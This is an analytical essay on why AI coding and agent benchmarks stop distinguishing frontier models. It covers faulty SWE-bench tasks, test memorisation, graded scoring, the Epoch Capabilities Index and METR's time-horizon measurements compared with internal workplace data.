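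OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

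The most common fault was a test that required details the task never mentioned. One task required a program to read type hints, but its tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution with any other function name failed. In other cases, the original programmer had fixed several problems at once, and the tests checked all of them even though the task described only one.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no agent could solve them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, three points above the best score at the time. This limit resembles ImageNet's label ceiling, and models can exceed both by learning the test's mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them included a parameter that the tests required but the task description did not, and the software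 version that had introduced it.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce about every task. All three reproduced details of some original descriptions or fixes. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

These experiments show that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much of the rise in scores came from memory. OpenAI's evidence therefore doesn't fully support its conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvement. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found no link between a task's age and how often the ten best agents solved it, although older fixes have had more time to spread across the web. They also cite a study in which models that saw only the problem report named the faulty file 76% of the time on SWE-bench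 Verified and 53% of the time on unfamiliar projects.

Even with perfect tasks, the leaderboard could no longer rank its top entries. Liu and colleagues ran a paired test on each of the 29 pairs of neighbours among the top 30 entries and found no significant differences. The same test found significant differences in 14 of 23 pairs on the original benchmark's full set of 2,294 tasks, where the entries also differed far more in ability. The leaderboard also doesn't compare models alone, because each entry combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, depending on the scaffold.

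OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The Decoder describes a task that asked for one space while the hidden test expected two. In the same publication, OpenAI withdraws its recommendation. A blog post by the software vendor Hyrax, *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026, less than five months after the original advice.

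A score of 80.3% would be impossible if every broken task rejected correct answers, so models must be passing some of the broken tasks. Either the tests are too lax, or the models guess or have memorized what the tests require.

### What pass/fail scoring hides

A pass/fail score discards information even when the tests work properly. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, asks an agent to speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query but records only whether it meets a threshold, so a query that barely passes gets the same score as one that runs ten times faster.

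Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, measured the effect of this by rescoring existing results. Their clearest case is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which solutions earn points for quality and can usually be improved. They used different scoring rules to sort the ten best models into groups whose members the benchmark could not distinguish. The table covers 95 models released after 2025, except for the last column, which covers 46 earlier ones.

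| Scoring rule | Groups among the ten best | S | Earlier models with zero on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass for matching the median human contestant | 1 | 1.00 | 9% |
| Pass for matching the contest winner | 2 | 0.08 | 89% |
| Graded credit | 3 | 0.03 | 0% |

S is a paired version of Akhtar and colleagues' index. It uses the differences between models on each task but keeps the reduced sample size. Under the first rule, the benchmark looks completely saturated. Raising the pass mark separates the newest models but makes the test useless for comparing most of the older ones. Graded credit separates both newer and older models, although it still divides the ten best older models into only two groups.

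For quantities such as speed, Dong and colleagues propose the score

s = G × min( 3, max( 0, log(J / J₀) / log(J₁ / J₀) ) )

G is 1 if the solution is valid and 0 if it is not. J is the measured result, J₀ is a baseline, and J₁ is the result of a strong human or expert solution. Suppose the expert makes a program four times as fast. An agent that doubles the speed scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that makes the program 16 times as fast scores 2. Because of the logarithm, each doubling adds the same amount to the score. The cap of 3 keeps a single task from dominating the average.

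The team also reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks with four models, changing the tests only to print the measured quantity. Pass/fail scoring could not separate Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a task about optimising a financial calculation, all three passed every time, but the median speed-up was 10.9-fold for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two. Graded scoring helped less over all 13 tasks. It separated four of the six pairs of models, one more than pass/fail scoring, and that extra separation was borderline.

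Graded scoring helps mainly when many runs already beat the pass mark. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning contests, pass/fail scoring separated the ten best models into four groups, while graded scoring separated them into only three. SWE-fficiency already used a continuous score, but its averaging method gave so much weight to failed tasks that the score separated the models less well than pass/fail did.

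Some agent benchmarks don't use pass/fail scoring. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of how well agents manage their own running time, lists 18 benchmarks, of which 11 define a pass/fail rule. PaperBench, in which agents try to replicate research papers, has no pass mark and gives partial credit for each part that works.

### Comparing the remedies

Adding questions is the most direct way to separate close systems, but it can be very expensive. Liu and colleagues estimate that separating a typical pair of neighbours at the top of SWE-bench Verified would take about 26,000 tasks of the same kind. The ten best entries all solve the same 285 tasks and fail the same 51, so most new tasks would add nothing to the comparison. Far fewer tasks would be needed if they exposed a consistent difference. If two systems had different results on about a tenth of all tasks, and one system solved 60% of those,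 900 tasks in total would be enough.

Removing the tasks that every leader solves makes a leaderboard look more informative without improving it. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top 30 systems on only the 209 tasks that still divided the top 20, the spread in scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. The paired tests still found no significant difference between neighbouring systems, because tasks on which both systems did equally well had never affected the results.

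Graded credit gets more information from the tasks a benchmark already has, which takes much less work than writing thousands of new ones. But a task must have a measurable quality, such as speed or cost, to be graded this way. Dong and colleagues found such a quality in 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks and in none of the 30 they sampled from SWE-bench Verified, where a bug is either fixed or not. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research, reports both a pass rate and an average margin over a human solution. That seems a sensible compromise, since an agent on this benchmark can beat the human's final score and still fail a requirement.

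Regularly replacing a benchmark's questions protects against memorised answers, but the benchmark may still fail to distinguish between systems. LiveBench replaces its questions to prevent memorisation but has one of the highest saturation indices in the study. Replacing questions also makes old and new scores harder to compare. Dong and colleagues tested a partial solution by splitting ALE-Bench into an "old" half and a harder "new" half. They could link the two scales almost as accurately by running three reference agents on both halves as by rerunning every old model.

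Error bars are the easiest remedy, and any leaderboard with results for each task could add them now. They would stop readers from treating a lead of one task as a real difference, though they wouldn't make the test more precise. Liu and colleagues recommend publishing groups instead of ranks. They divide the top 30 on SWE-bench Verified into three groups, or two with a stricter correction for the number of comparisons, so a leaderboard would have to state its grouping rule.

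Ordinary error bars don't account for faulty tests. Dong and colleagues used results from a stricter set of tests for SWE-bench Verified, which rejected 17.7% of the median agent's previously passing solutions. Neighbouring agents on the leaderboard were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Repairing the tests in such a benchmark should come before adding tasks, because new tasks of the same kind would probably have the same faults.

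Akhtar and colleagues also want designers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark. Progress is hard to follow when developers simply stop reporting one. Dong and colleagues examined 57 documents released with major new models and found that only a third of the agent results could be compared with those for the same company's previous flagship model. Some researchers respond by combining many benchmarks into one measure of capability.

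A test that no longer separates the leaders may still be useful for weaker models. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Indian models have their strongest results on MMLU and MATH-500, two tests for which several leading developers no longer publish scores. The published figures don't show how far those models are behind the leaders. The research group Epoch AI still lists *SWE-bench Verified* rather than retiring it outright, but labels it "Flawed", so the old scores remain available with a warning.

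A benchmark is harder to retire when it is written into regulation. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind Akhtar and colleagues' study, warns that governments often can't update fixed lists of benchmarks as fast as the tests go out of date. A regulator could then treat a high score on a faulty test as settling a question about a model's abilities.

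## Measuring capability when single benchmarks no longer separate systems

A leaderboard shows the same five-point gain when a system goes from 50% to 55% as when it goes from 90% to 95%, but the first change removes a tenth of the system's errors and the second removes half. The second gain may also be harder, because the last questions are often the hardest. Some of those questions may have wrong reference answers, so the extra points may come from matching those wrong answers, as they do above ImageNet's label ceiling.

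Equal gains in score therefore do not represent equal gains in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes the same criticism of other measures. Elo ratings, which rank systems by their head-to-head results, translate into chances of winning, but a fixed rise in rating does not correspond to a fixed gain in skill.

A single test also covers a limited range. *A benchmark is a sensor* considers a designer who can write 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally difficult, the test precisely separates models near that level but cannot separate others. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers more models, but few questions suit each one, so the results are noisy. Researchers who want to follow progress over several years have tried to overcome this limit by putting many tests on a common scale or by expressing difficulty in hours of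 human work.

### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI keeps up to date. It borrows from item response theory, which specialists in educational testing developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

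expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty but different slopes. A model's score rises from 20% to 80% when its capability increases by about 35 ECI points for WeirdML and about 13 for ARC-AGI.

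The formula also quantifies how much the value of a score point varies. Raising a WeirdML score from 50% to 55% takes about 2.5 ECI points, while raising it from 90% to 95% takes more than 9.

Nobody knows C, D or α in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them together from published scores. In an invented example of how this links two tests, both have a slope of 0.1 and the easy test's difficulty is set at 100.

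| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | not taken | 100 |
| Q | 88% | 27% | 120 |
| R | not taken | 73% | 140 |

Model Q took both tests. It scored 88% on the easy test, which puts it 20 points above that test's difficulty, at 120. It scored 27% on the hard test, which puts it 10 points below that test's difficulty, so the hard test's difficulty must be 130. R's 73% on the hard test then places R at 140. Although P and R took no test in common, the method puts them 40 points apart.

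The link between the tests is only as reliable as the scores of the models that took both. If Q's developer had trained it specially for the hard test and Q had scored 50%, the test's estimated difficulty would have fallen to 120 and R's estimated capability to 130, even with R's answers unchanged. Such distortions are smaller when the tests share many models, unless the developers all trained for the same test. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

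Combining benchmarks does not restore a saturated test's ability to separate systems. Scores near 0% or 100% are consistent with a wide range of capabilities, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Extending the scale upwards still requires harder tests. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have yet done well on them.

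Epoch AI sets the ECI's arbitrary units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. On a given benchmark, every ten-point gain in ECI multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor, which is 2.2 on WeirdML. The factor is constant because of the formula used. A different formula could stretch one part of the scale and compress another while leaving the models in much the same order, so a bend in the ECI trend is weaker evidence than a change in ranking.

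A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that OpenAI abandoned, than their overall capability predicted. The Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, and Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that a single axis of difficulty cannot represent tests that are trivial for people but hard for models, and tries four axes instead. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can also inflate the index by tuning models for its component benchmarks.

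Some evidence suggests that the index captures more than its component tests do. Ho and colleagues used it to predict the length of task each model could complete, as measured by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data.

### Tasks measured in human time

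METR proposed this second measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-4's is about four minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR arrives at such figures. The version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software, each with a program that checks the result. METR pays software engineers to attempt a task, typically about four times in all, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it could not get valid times this way and used an expert's figure. Each AI model then attempts the tasks repeatedly, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

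log( p / (1 − p) ) = a − b × log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and a and b are numbers fitted for each model. The 50% horizon is 2^(a/b), the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero. If b is 0.7 and the 50% horizon is 4 hours, the curve gives 80% success on one-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks, so the model's 80% horizon is only one hour.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) notes that a time horizon is measured in the time people take to do a task, not in how long an agent can work unattended. The curve also doesn't show how the risk of failure changes as an agent works through a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains that tasks of different lengths also differ in other ways. If some tasks carry a high constant risk per minute and others a low one, the combined curve will look as if the risk falls over time.

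Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship between the two from the data and found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. They do not dispute the exponential growth in horizons, since their fit does not use release dates.

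The growth rate is more dependable than any one horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if all the human times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Changing the tasks affects the growth rate more than uncertainty in the human times does. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 when METR enlarged its task set.

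### Too few long tasks

The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Suppose a model completes 80% of the 8-hour tasks and the set contains nothing longer. Its 50% horizon then lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on b, the steepness of the curve. The horizon is 32 hours if b is 0.7, 16 hours if b is doubled, and about 125 hours if b is halved.

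*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 tasks in the set were longer than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR excludes models with horizons above 16 hours when it fits the trend.

Adding longer tasks takes a lot of engineers' time. Four attempts at a half-hour task take two hours, while four attempts at a one-week task take 160. Cotra, who works at METR, also doubts that the measure stays meaningful for tasks that long. Several people can divide a month-long project into parts, but they can't usefully share the work of fixing one bug. If most year-long projects are collections of shorter jobs, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably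 won't fully work, because splitting up a project cleanly is itself a long and difficult task. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring how long a task takes a team instead of one person.

### METR's update of 20 November 2026

METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), addresses both the shortage of long tasks and the narrowness of METR's test by including much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This doubling time, about 110 days, is close to METR's first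 estimate for the period since 2024.

Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

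These findings limit what the work-week figure can mean. People's times on the longest tasks are estimates, and the growth comes mainly from work that a program can check. Developers can train models on such work by rewarding correct answers automatically, which is much harder when nobody can quickly judge an answer. But the evaluation-design task has its own weakness, because if every model gets zero, it cannot show whether newer models are getting closer to a useful design.

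### Shorter horizons inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), published a day after METR's update, the writer Ramez Naam argues that such charts badly mislead people about real work. He compares them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI agents. At 80% success, the horizon he derives from benchmarks is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the benchmark horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, implying internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

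The companies' own documents support the general picture. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, but a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The company says it has an automated "research intern" that can, under human direction, do work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, and failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the running of trained models. Google's safety report on its latest model, *Gemini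 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant overall acceleration of AI research and says people are still involved even where AI has automated parts of the work.

The strongest reply to Naam is that an 80% horizon is very sensitive to workplace requests that fail however short they are, because they are impossible, too vague to fulfil, or wrongly recorded as failures. If 15% of requests fail for these reasons, the model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of one hour sees its 50% horizon fall only to 2.8 hours, but its 80% horizon falls to 15 minutes. If 19% fail, the 80% horizon is 3 minutes, and at 20% it disappears. Naam includes impossible tasks in his list of objections to answer, but unless the companies publish the share of such requests, outsiders can't tell how much of a 33-fold gap reflects the agents' abilities.

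The two sides of the comparison also measure human time differently. METR timed engineers it hired, while an OpenAI researcher who knows the surrounding code would probably finish the same job much faster. The same job would therefore count as a longer task in METR's set than at OpenAI. Naam's benchmark figures are also converted from ECI scores rather than measured directly, but conversion errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so a 33-fold error would require a mistake of about 25 points, more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

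A large gap between benchmark and workplace tasks remains at a 50% success rate as well. OpenAI's agents completed slightly less than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. If the work-week figure is METR's usual 50% horizon, benchmark tasks are still ten to twenty times as long as workplace tasks that agents complete at a similar rate. So Naam is right that a manager should not use METR's chart to decide how long a job to give an agent, although the chart is not wrong about the tasks it covers. METR had itself written in 2025 that the link to real-world impact was unclear.

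Slow growth would undermine forecasts more than a constant gap, which would only delay the same trend. But OpenAI's September document also shows researchers giving agents longer and higher-level work as the agents improved. If researchers now try agents on messier four-hour jobs than they did in June, the success rate on four-hour jobs can stay flat even as the agents improve. A few months of usage data are not enough to distinguish slow progress from more ambitious requests.

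### Telling a capability gain from a score gain

Testing a model on new items is the most direct way to check a claimed gain. It shows whether the model has learned a skill or the answers to one test, as the rebuilt ImageNet test set did for image classifiers. A model that keeps its lead on new programming problems is probably better at that kind of problem, but this is only weak evidence of how well it handles vague requests to change a large company's code.

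Varied tasks can show how far a gain extends if they cover the areas where the gain is in doubt. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up where answers are harder to check. Adding ten more programming tests to an index would make the estimate more precise but would not show whether progress has sped up in those other areas. Tests of judgement such as METR's would help show this, but they are harder to build. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

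Usage records come closest to showing whether an agent gets real work done, but the mix of requests keeps changing. A company could fix this by saving a sample of past requests, including ones that failed, and rerunning them with each new model. The people who made the requests would judge the results without knowing which model produced them. Completing more of the old requests with less help would be better evidence of a useful gain than a higher ECI score or a rise in usage.

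Outsiders would need to see the results, and companies have reasons to withhold them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.
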